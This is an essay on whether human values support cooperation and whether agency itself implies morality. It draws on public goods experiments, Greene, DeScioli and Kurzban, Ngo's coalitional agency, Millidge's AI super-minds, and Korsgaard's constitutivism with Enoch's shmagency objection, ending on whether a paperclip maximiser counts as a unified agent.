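Taxation changes the choice that each person faces. If one of the million galaxy owners decides only what to do with her own galaxy, she should use it to simulate herself. If she votes on whether to make everyone fund the shared good, she is choosing between outcomes she values at 1 and 1,000, so even her weak moral concern gives her a strong reason to vote for it. The law then prevents anyone from taking the benefit and keeping their galaxy. But a tax also forces people to fund aims they don't share, and a minority's moral aims may get no money.

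A voluntary contract would avoid this. Under an assurance contract, people agree to pay only if enough others also sign. If the contract requires everyone to sign, nobody can free-ride, but a single refusal voids it. With a million people who are each independently 99.9999% likely to sign, it would succeed about 37% of the time.

If the contract requires only 90% to sign, each person may hope that the others will reach the threshold without her. In one Forethought calculation, 1,000 people value the shared good 1% as much as their own simulations. If everyone is equally likely to sign, and nobody could do better by changing her decision, the contract succeeds about 33% of the time. In another, 100 million people could each gain the equivalent of $900 by paying $1, but the contract succeeds only 0.001% of the time.

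Beings who could rewrite their own values might have another way to free-ride. Someone who expected to be offered a contract to help fund a shared good could stop caring about that good, so that nobody would ask her to pay. The others would then fund what she used to want. But if everyone did this, nobody would fund it. For these reasons, Forethought tentatively considers government the best way to fund moral public goods.

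These results depend on people's preferences. People who always spend a fixed share of their money on moral causes, as many seem to do now, wouldn't spend more because coordination made each dollar go further. People could also coordinate to fund something bad. Forethought mentions excessive punishment of wrongdoers, which many people might value a little but few would pay for alone.

### Would fully moral people supply what is missing?

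Besides good values, cooperation requires something different in each of these cases. Whiff needs only to expect that Poof will push. Even if Anna were certain that Ben would help her child, she could still spare the child two more weeks of illness by helping it herself, so she and Ben need a commitment that both will keep. When exactly one person should push, Whiff and Poof need a way to choose between two equally good outcomes.

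One reply is that fully moral people would supply all of this themselves. They would look for others willing to help, say what they intended to do, keep their promises even when breaking them would benefit their own children, and vote for the tax. This is partly right, because many people dislike free-riding and feel bound by promises, and these motives are as much a part of human values as love for one's children.

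If "fully moral" means having every disposition that cooperation requires, then fully moral people are disposed to cooperate by definition, which tells us little about people with ordinary human values. Those values include both loyalty to one's children and respect for promises, and people can disagree about which matters more. Anna, whose child is ill for five weeks, may sincerely believe that the promise matters more, while Ben believes just as sincerely that his child does, even though both are trying to do the right thing.

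Moral people also can't control what others believe about them. They might avoid this difficulty if they all reasoned alike, because each could then treat her own choice as evidence of what the others would choose. Forethought thinks that such reasoning could remove the incentive to free-ride. Any of the million galaxy owners would have reason to fund the shared good if her choice to do so were evidence that at least a thousand others would too. But this works only for agents who accept this reasoning and have good reason to think that others decide as they do.

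Someone with excellent values may find nobody to cooperate with. Regan quotes the philosopher Colin Strang on a lifeboat that takes two people to launch. If only one person volunteers, all she can do is offer to help and wait.

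## What experiments show about human values and cooperation

Real people have a mixture of motives, unlike the parents and button-pushers in the philosophers' examples, who have only the values the examples give them. Economists have studied how mixed motives affect cooperation by paying volunteers to play public goods games. Some motives in these games sustain cooperation, others undermine it, and sometimes the same motive does both.

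### Paying to punish free-riders

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, put 112 students into groups of four. Each student received 20 tokens per round, and every token put into a common project returned 0.4 tokens to each member. Contributing a token therefore made the contributor 0.6 tokens poorer and the group as a whole 0.6 tokens richer.

The students played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. In the rounds with punishment, they saw what each member had contributed and could then assign points to one another. Each point took away 10% of the recipient's earnings for that round. The punisher paid from 1 token for one point up to 30 tokens for ten. Some groups stayed together. Others changed members at random after every round, so a punisher in those groups could hardly expect to benefit if a free-rider behaved better later. If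 everyone were selfish and knew that everyone else was too, nobody would punish and nobody would contribute.

| | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment | Last round without punishment | Last round with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that changed every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Groups that stayed together | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the groups that stayed together, students who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average. Suppose three members put in 15 tokens each and the fourth puts in nothing. The free-rider earns 38 tokens, but 6.8 points reduce this to about 12. She would have kept 29 if she had contributed 15 like the others and not been punished.

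People gave up money to punish strangers, which is strong evidence that some human motives support cooperation. The motive seems to be anger, since the students reported stronger negative feelings the further someone fell below the group's standard. The same two economists reached a similar conclusion from a follow-up experiment in 2002.

People can punish cheats out of anger rather than concern for the victim. *Altruistic punishment is connected to trait anger, not trait altruism* (2018) describes a game in which an observer could either punish an unfair player or compensate the person who had lost out. Punishment was associated with a tendency to get angry, not with trait altruism. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* suggests that such anger evolved because it benefits the punisher. Someone committed to punishing cheats, even at a loss, may be less likely to get cheated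 herself. An experiment that hides people's commitments from each other removes this benefit, so the punishment looks purely altruistic.

People also punish selfishness among neighbours they know. *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* (2024) reports that in three of four rural communities in Colombia, people with a reputation for selfishness were clearly more likely to be punished, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.84. In the fourth, a highland community, the correlation was only 0.12 and could easily have been due to chance.

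### Fairness towards strangers

People in 15 very different populations played similar games about fairness. One player typically divided a sum of money, and another player, or an observer, could give up some of their own money to punish an unequal division. Some people in every population did so, and they did it more often as the divisions became more unequal. But some populations punished much more than others, and those that did also tended to give more away.

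The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported in 2010 that people shared more equally with strangers if they bought more of their food in markets, or if they belonged to a world religion such as Islam or Christianity. These are correlations, so trade may teach people to treat strangers fairly, or fair-minded people may find it easier to trade. Either way, how fairly people treat strangers seems to depend heavily on where they live. The level of fairness to strangers that large markets require is therefore probably not universal, though some sense of fairness may be.

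Cooperation also depends on what people expect others to do. In single-round public goods games, people in the United States and Britain cooperated more than people in Morocco and Turkey. People in all four countries were about equally willing to cooperate if others did, and about equally willing to punish. The difference came mostly from how much they expected others to contribute.

### Punishing people who cooperate

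In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a version of the Zurich economists' game in 16 cities with 1,120 undergraduates of similar age and background. The groups of four stayed together for ten rounds. Each punishment point now took 3 tokens from the recipient and 1 from the punisher. The researchers studied "antisocial punishment", which they defined as punishing someone who had contributed at least as much as the punisher.

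Antisocial punishment occurred in every city, but it was rare in Boston and most severe in Muscat and Athens. In some cities, students punished generous members as harshly as free-riders. The table gives average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in six of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
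| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Students in Muscat contributed slightly more than those in Boston when nobody could punish, so the gap of eight tokens in the last column can't be explained by students in Muscat being less generous to begin with. Punishment nearly doubled contributions in Boston and made no difference in Muscat. Across the 16 cities, the correlation between antisocial punishment and contributions was −0.90.

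Revenge is a likely reason for antisocial punishment. Students didn't know who had punished them, but a free-rider could guess that it was one of the larger contributors. In most of the cities, people who had received more punishment in one round inflicted more antisocial punishment in the next. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that some participants enjoyed dominating others, resented do-gooders for making them look bad, or wanted more from low contributors who had given as much as they had.

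Antisocial punishment was more severe in countries with a weaker rule of law and in those where people were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare-dodging. People who trust the courts may have less reason to take revenge. But undergraduates in one city are a narrow sample of a country, and these correlations can't show what caused what.

*People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) reports an experiment that varied how many people cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma and found more antisocial punishment where cooperation was common. This makes it less likely that low cooperation causes antisocial punishment. The result fits better with the reverse explanation, that people stop cooperating when others punish them for it.

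### When punishment benefits the group

Punishment can leave a group worse off even when it targets people who contribute little. In the 16-city game, each token contributed made the group 0.6 tokens richer, but each punishment point destroyed 4 tokens in total. A point therefore had to raise later contributions by almost 7 tokens to make up for the loss.

Alsobay, Rand and colleagues ran the largest recent test, reported in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026). They recruited 7,100 people online and varied 14 features of a public goods game at once, including group size, the number of rounds and whether members could talk. Most earlier experiments had changed only one or two features, so nobody could tell which mattered most or how they interacted.

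The researchers measured each group's earnings on a scale where 0 is what it would earn if nobody contributed and 1 is what it would earn if everybody contributed everything. In their first set of games, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what people had, but it lowered earnings from 0.71 to 0.63. They then ran 20 new pairs of games several times each to check the result. Average earnings fell again with punishment, from 0.72 to 0.68, though this drop was not quite statistically significant. The effect varied widely across the new settings. In the most favourable one, punishment raised earnings from 0.63 to 0.81, and in the least favourable it cut them from 0.72 to 0.40.

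Whether members could communicate was the best single predictor of whether punishment would help, though the effect of communication depended on other features, such as the length of the game. The early Zurich experiments showed that people will punish free-riders and that contributions then rise. Both findings have held up, but they do not show that a group generally gains from its members' willingness to punish.

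The effect of punishment also depends on how contributions combine. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, ran experiments in southern Europe, where antisocial punishment is common. In the ordinary public goods game, it reduced cooperation, as it had in Athens. In a second game, where the lowest contribution determined what the whole group received, punishment made the group substantially better off. The participants came from the same culture, so the difference must come mainly from the rules.

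A similar point applies to people who punish for profit, like the Japanese monitors who collected money and saké from timber thieves. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (2025) describes an experiment with 950 people. One player received $20 and could keep it all or give half to another player, while a third could take away some of the first player's money. The first player shared less often when they knew that the third would earn a bonus for punishing. A punisher who gains by fining anyone threatens generous people as well as selfish ones, so sharing offers little protection. The Japanese villages avoided this problem as long as their monitors could collect only from people who had broken the rules.

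### Favouring one's own group

Games played within a single group don't test how people treat outsiders. The economists Helen Bernhard, Urs Fischbacher and Ernst Fehr included outsiders in an experiment, published in 2006, with members of small indigenous groups in Papua New Guinea. One person could share money with another who had none, and an observer could pay to punish selfishness. Observers punished much more when the victim belonged to their own group, whichever group the selfish person came from. People deciding whether to share also expected leniency from observers in their own group and behaved more selfishly in front of them.

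The observers did punish selfishness towards outsiders, so their sense of fairness extended beyond the group, but it was much weaker there. It may therefore leave strangers largely unprotected.

In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021) tested 18,411 people for a milder kind of favouritism. Each participant had 10 units of money and could send any amount to a partner, who would receive double that amount. If both partners sent everything, each would end with 20 units. Every participant made 12 such decisions, with partners who were compatriots, foreigners or of unknown nationality.

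On average, people sent about 41% of their money. In all 42 countries they sent more to compatriots, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. Making decisions public led people to send more to every kind of partner, so a wish to look good in front of compatriots can't explain the favouritism. The favouritism was no weaker in countries with stronger courts, more effective governments or more religious populations. Good institutions therefore don't seem to reduce it, though they do seem to reduce antisocial punishment.

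The difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and people still sent money to foreigners. Romano and colleagues attribute it to a wish to help compatriots. They found no sign of a wish to harm anyone else, but acknowledge that their game was not well suited to detecting one. Most decisions involved imaginary money, although tests with real payments in Brazil, India and Poland gave similar results.

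### How generosity and hostility could evolve together

In 2007, the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles published a model that links altruism within a group to hostility towards outsiders. Each person in the model is either altruistic towards her own group or not, and either hostile or tolerant towards other groups.

| | Hostile to outsiders | Tolerant of outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | Helps her group and fights for it | Helps her group and trades with others |
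| Not altruistic | Is hostile but leaves the fighting to others | Trades with others and gives nothing away |

Altruists lose out to free-riders, and hostile people miss the gains from trade. People who are both altruistic and hostile have both disadvantages and also risk dying in war. But a group with many such fighters tends to defeat its neighbours, and its descendants then take over the neighbours' land.

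Suppose two groups have 100 people each, with 60 fighters in the first and 20 in the second. The first group wins a war in which six of its fighters die, and the survivors' descendants occupy both territories. The fighters' share of the winning group has fallen from 60% to about 57%, because only fighters died. But their share of the population across both territories has risen from 40% to about 57%.

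In Choi and Bowles's simulations, populations usually had either many altruistic fighters and frequent wars, or mostly tolerant people who gave nothing away and little war. This counts against the view that more altruism means wider cooperation, since the groups that got along with each other contained the fewest altruists.

War is itself a large cooperative project, and *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* lists it alongside irrigation and shared fisheries as a large venture whose evolution is hard to explain. The model offers one explanation of how people came to take part in war, but that explanation depends on how often early human groups fought and how completely the winners replaced the losers. The model shows only that generosity and hostility could have evolved together. The 42-nation experiment gives it only partial support, because favouring compatriots is much milder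 than being willing to fight foreigners.

### Values that people refuse to trade

People who have rejected an offer sometimes become angrier when someone adds more money or goods to it, if the offer concerns a sacred value, meaning something they refuse to exchange for money or other material goods. A paperclip maximiser that rejected an offer would never become angrier because someone added more paperclips.

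Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues tested this in a 2007 study of Jewish settlers in the occupied territories, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students. They presented imaginary peace deals that required participants to give up something many of them held sacred, such as land or the refugees' right to return. Some versions added a large material benefit, and others added a symbolic concession in which the other side gave up one of its own sacred claims.

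Among people who considered the issue sacred, the material benefit increased anger and support for violence, while the symbolic concession reduced both. The material benefit may look like a bribe to someone who holds the land sacred, whereas an economist would expect it to make a deal more attractive or, at worst, to have no effect.

*Cultural evolution in adaptive management of grassroots activism in BC, Canada* summarises Atran's explanation. People compromise readily over ordinary values. But when a position has become a mark of belonging to a group they feel is under threat, they may see an offer to negotiate as a further threat and hold the position more firmly. *What Sustains Wars* (2025) also warns that trying to buy off devoted fighters could backfire. *Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence?* (2015), which studied young Israeli Jews, concludes that their support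 for violence had more to do with justice and meaning than with improving their circumstances.

Much of this evidence comes from a single region and from answers to hypothetical cases, and many people who agree with a statement about violence would not commit it. The effect of symbolic concessions also shows that sacred values don't rule out agreement, though they change what a negotiator has to offer. A negotiator who doesn't understand this may make things worse with a generous offer.

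### Groups with different moralities

People can also be fair and unselfish by their own standards and still conflict with people whose standards differ. The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene argues in *Moral Tribes* (2013) that this is the typical moral problem of the modern world. He imagines several tribes of herders living around a forest, each with its own way of stopping its members from overgrazing. One divides the pasture into private plots, for example, while another owns all its animals in common. A fire then clears the forest, new grass grows, and all the tribes move in. Each tries to live by its own rules and regards the others as unjust.

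Greene distinguishes the conflict between "me" and "us" from the conflict between "us" and "them". He thinks moral emotions such as guilt, gratitude and indignation evolved to settle the first kind of conflict, and usually succeed. Between groups, they make matters worse, because each side becomes indignant in defense of its own rules. He recommends slow, deliberate reasoning for these disputes, with everyone's happiness as a common measure.

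Greene's account explains how human values could support cooperation inside a society and obstruct it outside, without anyone being wicked. His remedy, which uses total happiness as a common measure, is more doubtful, because someone who thinks that property rights or a holy place matters more would see that measure as another tribe's morality. Also, not all conflicts between groups come from different moralities. Two tribes that both believed in private plots could still fight over who owned the best one.

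### Choosing sides

Greene assumes that morality evolved to help people cooperate. The psychologists Peter DeScioli and Robert Kurzban deny this and argue that moral judgement evolved to help bystanders choose sides in other people's disputes.

Suppose two people in a village quarrel and ten neighbours have to take sides. If five support each, the fight may be long, and everyone involved could get hurt. If all ten support the same person, it will probably end quickly. The neighbours therefore want to take the same side, and they need a way to choose which one.

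Villagers taking sides in a dispute could all support whoever is stronger, but then the strongest villager could take whatever he liked. They could each support their own friends, but this might divide them evenly. DeScioli and Kurzban propose that moral rules solve the problem by acting as Schelling points. If everyone knows that a certain act is wrong, everyone can side against whoever did it, even if that person is powerful or a friend.

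On this account, the rule doesn't have to make anyone better off. A ban on eating a harmless food would work as well as a ban on theft, as long as everyone knew the rule and could tell who had broken it. This would help explain taboos that have no obvious use. It would also explain why many people condemn killing one person to save five, since neighbours can agree more easily on who did the killing than on whose plan would have had the best results.

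DeScioli and Kurzban have more difficulty explaining why moral rules are so similar. If people could use any widely known rule to choose sides, we would expect the rules to vary much more than they do in the 60 societies where ethnographers recorded praise for loyalty, reciprocity and respect for property. Perhaps both theories are partly right, and villages that happened to side against thieves prospered more than those that sided against people who ate harmless foods.

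If bystanders do choose sides in this way, moral values lead people to coordinate against whoever breaks a rule, which helps cooperation only when the rule itself helps cooperation. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017) finds that punishment among equals can keep harmful norms in place as well as useful ones. It notes that people also punish those who break norms of sexual purity.

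### Would people keep these values on reflection?

Someone who believes that human values lead to cooperation could object that revenge, spite and tribal loyalty are impulses rather than human values, because people would give them up if they were calm, well informed and thinking carefully. On this view, only the values people would keep under those conditions should count.

This is plausible for spite. A student who has punished a generous stranger, and made everyone poorer, may well regret it. It is less plausible for loyalty. Special concern for their own children kept Parfit's two parents from cooperating, but most people who reflect on that concern decide they were right to have it. Many people feel the same about their country. Sacred values are even harder to dismiss, because some people have thought about them for decades and organised their lives around them. In societies that prize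 honour, some people defend even revenge after reflecting on it.

The objection also changes the claim from one about what humans care about, which includes revenge and status, to one about the values that would survive reflection. If reflection counts as good only when someone gives up the values that damage cooperation, then the remaining values will lead to cooperation partly by definition. Experiments could not count against such a claim, since any value that made people fight would be excluded.

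A fairer test would not mention cooperation. A value might fail it by depending on a factual mistake, or because the person who has the value wishes she didn't. Hatred based on a false rumour would fail, and so would much spite. But someone who sends more money to compatriots need not be mistaken about anything, and may be glad to be like that. This test does not settle in advance whether reflective people would cooperate, and the answer could differ from person to person.

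Reflection that removed the destructive motives could also remove some of the useful ones, because the anger that makes people punish free-riders is close to the anger that makes free-riders take revenge. Calm and forgiving people might contribute without any threat, but if even a few of them were selfish, the others would need a reason other than anger to pay for punishment. They could leave punishment to courts and police, as Herrmann and colleagues think modern states do, partly to prevent revenge.

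## Whether agency itself depends on cooperation

A person can be both angry with a free-rider and fond of him, but she has to settle on one action. Some philosophers and AI researchers see this as a kind of cooperation between the parts of her mind. If every agent consists of cooperating parts, no agent could exist without cooperation. And if parts could cooperate only by following something like moral rules, every agent would have the beginnings of a morality. A paperclip maximiser would then be impossible, or at least much less alien than it seems.

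### Cells and bodies

A human body contains roughly 30 trillion human cells, whose distant ancestors lived alone and reproduced separately. The change from single cells to bodies, called the multicellular transition, happened independently in the ancestors of animals, plants and several other groups. Only eggs and sperm carry an animal's genes into the next generation. Most of its cells, such as the liver cells that process food and toxins, have no descendants that outlive it. Hamilton's rule explains why this arrangement can last, because a body's cells all descend from one fertilised egg and, new mutations aside, have a relatedness of 1.

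Cancer begins when mutations make a cell divide when it shouldn't. The cell's descendants carry the mutations but its neighbours don't, so their shared ancestry no longer keeps their interests together. If all the descendants survived and kept dividing, there would be more than a billion of them after thirty divisions. Selection inside the body favours the lineages that divide fastest, just as it favours free-riders inside a group. The success is usually brief, because the tumour dies with the body. (One cancer of dogs has escaped this fate for thousands of years by spreading from dog to dog during mating.)

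Bodies have several defences. Damaged cells often destroy themselves, and immune cells kill many that don't. Elephants have far more cells that could go wrong than humans do. They also have about twenty copies of a gene that helps trigger damaged cells' self-destruction, while humans have one.

Starting each new body from a single cell also defends against selfish cells. Suppose one cell in a hundred carries a mutation for selfish growth. If each new body grew from a random clump of a hundred cells, about 63% of bodies would start with at least one mutant. If each grew from one cell, only 1% would, and those bodies would consist entirely of mutants and probably fail.

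Slime moulds lack this last protection. In the best-studied species, the cells live separately in the soil until food runs out, and then thousands of them crawl together into one body. About a fifth of them die forming a stalk, which lifts the rest so they can spread as spores. The cells may come from different lineages, and some lineages contribute less than their share of the stalk. Millidge suggests that AI minds might also come together for a while and then separate. If so, they too would have to decide which of them make sacrifices for the rest.

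None of this requires a moral motive. A damaged liver cell destroys itself without any concern for the liver. Like the worker ants, cells cooperate only in the biologists' loose sense. A murderer's cells also work together as well as a saint's, so whatever holds a body together places almost no constraint on the person's values.

The claim that every agent consists of smaller agents that cooperate also has a logical problem. The smaller agents would have to consist of still smaller ones, and so on down to molecules and beyond. At some level there must be an agent whose parts are not agents. A chess program may be an example, since it pursues checkmate skillfully but its lines of code cannot defect.

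### Groups that disagree with all their members

The parts of a firm or a committee are people, who can cooperate in the full sense. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that such a group can be an agent in its own right if it forms consistent views and acts on them. This is difficult even when every member is honest and reasonable.

In one of Pettit's examples, a company's employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise so the company can install a guard against electric shocks. They agree that they should if and only if the danger is serious, the guard would work, and they could bear the loss of pay.

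| | Is the danger serious? | Would the guard work? | Is the loss bearable? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Dan | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Erin | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each employee rejects one of the conditions, so each votes against giving up the pay rise. But each condition still has majority support. If they vote on both the conditions and the purchase, the group will accept every condition but unanimously reject the guard. If they vote only on the conditions and then draw the conclusion, they will buy a guard that none of them thinks they should buy. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

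They also proved that changing the voting rule cannot remove the problem. No procedure can always give a group complete and consistent views if it allows members to hold any consistent views, gives them all an equal say, and settles every question in the same way, using only what members think about that question. A group that wants to be consistent must therefore sometimes depart from what its members think about a particular question.

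The three employees may all weigh safety against money in the same way and disagree only about the facts. But groups can have similar trouble when their members' values differ. Suppose a town can afford only one of a park, a library and a road. One councillor prefers the park, then the library, then the road. Another prefers the library, then the road, then the park, and a third prefers the road, then the park, then the library. The park beats the library by two votes to one, the library beats the road, and the road beats the park. Each councillor has a favourite but the town does not, and what it builds may depend on which pair the councillors vote on first.

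Even when human values hold a group together, the group's own goal need not resemble them. A company that makes paperclips may employ a thousand people, none of whom cares about paperclips. They work to feed their children or pay for holidays, and the company makes as many paperclips as it can sell.

### Minds that join voluntarily

Millidge expects that AI systems might merge into "super-minds", much as single cells formed bodies. He thinks this would limit what a super-mind could want, because a mind that grows by attracting others has to offer them something, whereas a programmer's mistake could give a lone AI any goal. A mind that cared only about paperclips, for example, would not appeal to minds that don't care about them. He infers that the super-mind's values would be some combination of its members' values, and he wonders whether a "mind liberalism" might let very different minds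 join without giving up most of what they care about.

This is plausible for minds of similar power that are free to refuse. But we learn little from the inference until someone specifies how much each member counts. Suppose ten minds agree to merge and give every member equal weight. If one of them makes 90 copies of itself beforehand, it and its copies will have 91% of the weight, and the other nine will have 1% each. The nine would refuse these terms if they knew about the copies and could do better alone. The ten could also agree to weight members by their resources, so that copying would gain nothing, but then a mind that began with 91% of the resources would have 91% of the weight.

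A super-mind could also consist only of copies of one AI. If that AI is a paperclip maximiser, the super-mind would combine its members' values, as Millidge predicts, but the result would be the original's values because every copy shares them.

Threats weaken the inference further. A mind that could earn 50 units of resources alone will not join the super-mind for less than 50. If the super-mind threatens to leave it with only 5, it will join for 6. Its values still get some weight, but how much depends on how badly the super-mind could hurt it.

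The super-mind's growth could have the same effect without an explicit threat. Suppose each of a hundred minds could get 100 units alone if none merged, and each mind that joins the super-mind reduces what an outsider can get by 1 unit.

| Minds that have already joined | What an outsider can get alone |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 50 | 50 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 99 | 1 |

The first mind to join needs an offer it values at about 100 units, while the last will accept anything better than 1. Everyone joins willingly, but the result mostly serves those who joined early. Millidge recognises that joining may eventually become better than staying independent, so everything ends up in one mind. He thinks shared values could spread this way, but late joiners could also lose nearly all their influence.

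The members may also have little in common. A mind that loves music and a mind that loves mathematics both want energy, security and honest accounts, because these are useful for almost any purpose. A paperclip maximiser would accept a constitution that protected only these. Liberal societies have concerts and chess clubs because their members want them, not because liberalism requires them.

### Agents as coalitions

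In *Coalitional agency*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposes treating an individual mind as a coalition of goals, each a smaller agent that tries to preserve itself and bargains with the others. A goal that gained influence early may keep some of it even after the larger agent becomes much more sophisticated, as a childhood ambition can still affect an adult. Ngo says he tries to respect the wishes of his younger selves in this way. He compares this to the United States, which began as a coalition of states and has had to balance their rights against central power ever since.

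On this view, an agent with one simple goal is a special case. It arises when the agent's drive to fit all its goals into one neat system becomes too strong for its other goals to bargain with. An AI might therefore resist turning into something like a paperclip maximiser, because the change would set back most of its goals.

It isn't clear what would make such bargains hold. A student who promised herself at 18 that she would become a doctor may realise at 25 that she would hate it, and her younger self can't enforce the promise. Ngo suggests that someone who breaks her past selves' promises has little reason to expect her future selves to keep hers, which gives her a reason to value self-loyalty as a general policy. But her future self will make its own decision, and may find her promises inconvenient however loyal she has been. Ngo leaves open whether a stable habit of this kind exists.

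Ngo has since asked how the parts could combine. Adding up their goals with fixed weights can leave one part with nothing, as in the merger between the paperclip and stapler maximisers. He thinks they would do better to agree on a procedure that each has an incentive to follow honestly. In the simplest example, one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. If the first cuts it 70 to 30, she will get the 30, so she cuts it evenly even if she dislikes the other person. For more complicated minds, he suggests markets for combining predictions, auctions for choosing plans and votes for settling values.

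One critic replied that two merging agents would want to capture every possible joint gain, and that mergers which do so produce an ordinary agent that maximises a single combined goal. Ngo thinks such mergers work only under idealised conditions. In practice, the merging parts would exaggerate their needs while bargaining, and a part that discovered it would get nothing would have a strong incentive to break the deal. His objection is good where the parts can lie and rebel, but weaker for minds that can inspect and rewrite their own parts.

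We don't yet have the mathematics to settle this. *Hierarchical Agency* argues that nobody has a good formal theory of "superagents" composed of "subagents" that treats both as the same kind of thing. A theory in which voters produce a contract would not be enough, because a contract isn't an agent.

Even if Ngo is right about how minds work, cutting and choosing works equally well whether the parties want cake or paperclips. His theory gives some reason to expect minds with many goals to be more common than minds with one, especially if large minds grow by merging smaller ones instead of designing new parts, but it does not imply that any of those goals will be kind. One sympathetic reader of *Coalitional agency* thought cooperation should become stronger as minds become more intelligent, but saw no guarantee that a superintelligent coalition would respect human values any more than humans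 respect those of ants.

### Korsgaard's argument from action to morality

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard makes a much more ambitious argument. In *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (1999), she argues that an action differs from a blush or a muscle spasm because it has an author, meaning that it comes from the person as a whole and not merely from some force at work inside them.

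Korsgaard finds the familiar picture of reason and passion fighting for control of a person puzzling, because it leaves no clear role for the person herself. If she is neither her reason nor her passion, it's unclear on what basis she could choose between them. If she doesn't choose, her behaviour is just the outcome of a struggle inside her.

Korsgaard prefers Plato's comparison between a soul and a city. The citizens ask for something, such as a road. The rulers decide whether to build it, and officials carry out the decision. Similarly, in a thirsty person, appetite proposes a drink, reason accepts or rejects the proposal, and "spirit", the part of the soul that feels anger and indignation, carries out the decision. Even when nothing is wrong with the drink and there is no conflict, reason accepts the proposal before the person moves towards the water.

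A city's constitution assigns roles to its citizens, which allows thousands of them to act as one. For Plato, injustice is taking over someone else's role. Korsgaard gives the example of a president who starts a war without the congressional approval the constitution requires. Just as robbers who cheated each other could not carry out a robbery, a person whose parts took over each other's roles could not properly act.

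Her route from there to morality runs through Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, the rule that one should act only on principles that one could will as universal laws. Pieced together from several of her works, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. An action must come from the agent as a whole.
2. An agent with competing desires is a whole only if she decides between them on some principle, instead of following whichever is strongest.
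3. The principle must cover more than the present occasion. Someone who made each decision without reference to any other would be no more than a series of impulses.
4. To act on a principle of this kind is to treat it as a universal law, as the categorical imperative requires.
5. The categorical imperative leads to the moral law, so anyone who acts at all has a commitment to morality.

The first two steps describe something real. A person who books a holiday, cancels it an hour later and then books it again makes little progress on either plan. But Garnett (2011), in *Practical reason and the unity of agency*, questions two key links in Korsgaard's argument, including the claim in step 3 that willing must be general.

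Even if step 3 is correct, a principle can cover every occasion in one person's life without giving any weight to other people. A burglar who always takes whatever is unlocked, and never anything else, is following a general rule. Korsgaard argues in other work that reasons are public, meaning that if something counts as a reason for one person, others must be able to share it. If so, the burglar would have to recognise his victims' reasons for wanting to keep their property. Most of the argument's moral content comes from the claim that reasons are public, which is much harder to derive from the need for a unified self than the earlier steps are.

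Korsgaard also has to explain why unjust people seem, as she notes, to be accomplishing things everywhere. She replies that a bad action is defective as an action because it comes partly from something at work in the person that threatens that person's unity. This fits an addict who steals from a friend and hates himself for it, but it's less convincing for a poisoner who has planned a murder for years and has no regrets. Rose-Barry (2017) argues in *Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls* that Korsgaard's account cannot adequately explain evil.

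### The shmagent

David Enoch's objection grants most of Korsgaard's argument, including the claim that nothing counts as an agent unless it aims to constitute itself in the way Korsgaard describes. In *Agency, shmagency* (2006), Enoch imagines someone who replies that she doesn't care about being an agent. She would be "perfectly happy being a shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks that aim. Instead of actions, she would perform "shmactions", which look the same.

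The objection relies on a comparison with games. Someone who moves a knight along a diagonal isn't playing chess, but this gives her a reason to stop only if she has a reason to play chess. Similarly, Enoch thinks the rules of agency would bind someone only if she had a reason to be an agent, and the rules can't supply that reason. In *Shmagency revisited* (2011), he directs the objection at constitutivism in general, the family of theories that try to ground norms in what makes something an action or an agent.

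Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency differs from chess because a person who leaves a chess game still uses her agency to consider whether to go back, and to play any other game. Even someone who decides to take a sleeping pill exercises her agency until the pill works. A shmagent who asks for a reason to be an agent is already asking for reasons, so she cannot be indifferent to that practice.

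Other philosophers think Enoch is wrong to demand a reason to be an agent. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if they had no reason to be agents. This limited claim seems right, since people can have duties as daughters or citizens without first having a reason to become either.

So Enoch's objection may not defeat constitutivism. But Ferrero defends only the claim that agency is inescapable, and deliberately leaves open whether any substantive moral rules follow from it. If the only inescapable rules are to form consistent plans and take the necessary means to one's ends, they apply to a poisoner as much as to a nurse, and require both to measure the dose carefully.

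### Is a paperclip maximiser unified?

The paperclip maximiser fits Korsgaard's description of a unified agent well. Some of its parts might propose plans, such as mining a particular asteroid. Another part estimates how many paperclips each plan would yield and selects the best, and its machines carry out the decision. No part takes over another's role, and the agent never follows a passing impulse. It acts on a general principle, to do whatever produces the most paperclips, and would want everyone to adopt that principle as a universal law.

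*How We Can Be Free*, a recent article on Kant, argues that two kinds of rule are essential to action, the categorical imperative and the hypothetical imperative. The hypothetical imperative tells an agent to take the means to its ends. The paperclip maximiser follows it almost perfectly, and something that never followed it could hardly be called an agent. But to show that the maximiser violates the categorical imperative, one would have to show that a human's wish to stay alive gives the maximiser a reason to leave her alone. The maximiser's unity doesn't supply that reason, since it can pursue paperclips consistently for a billion years without recognising any such reason.

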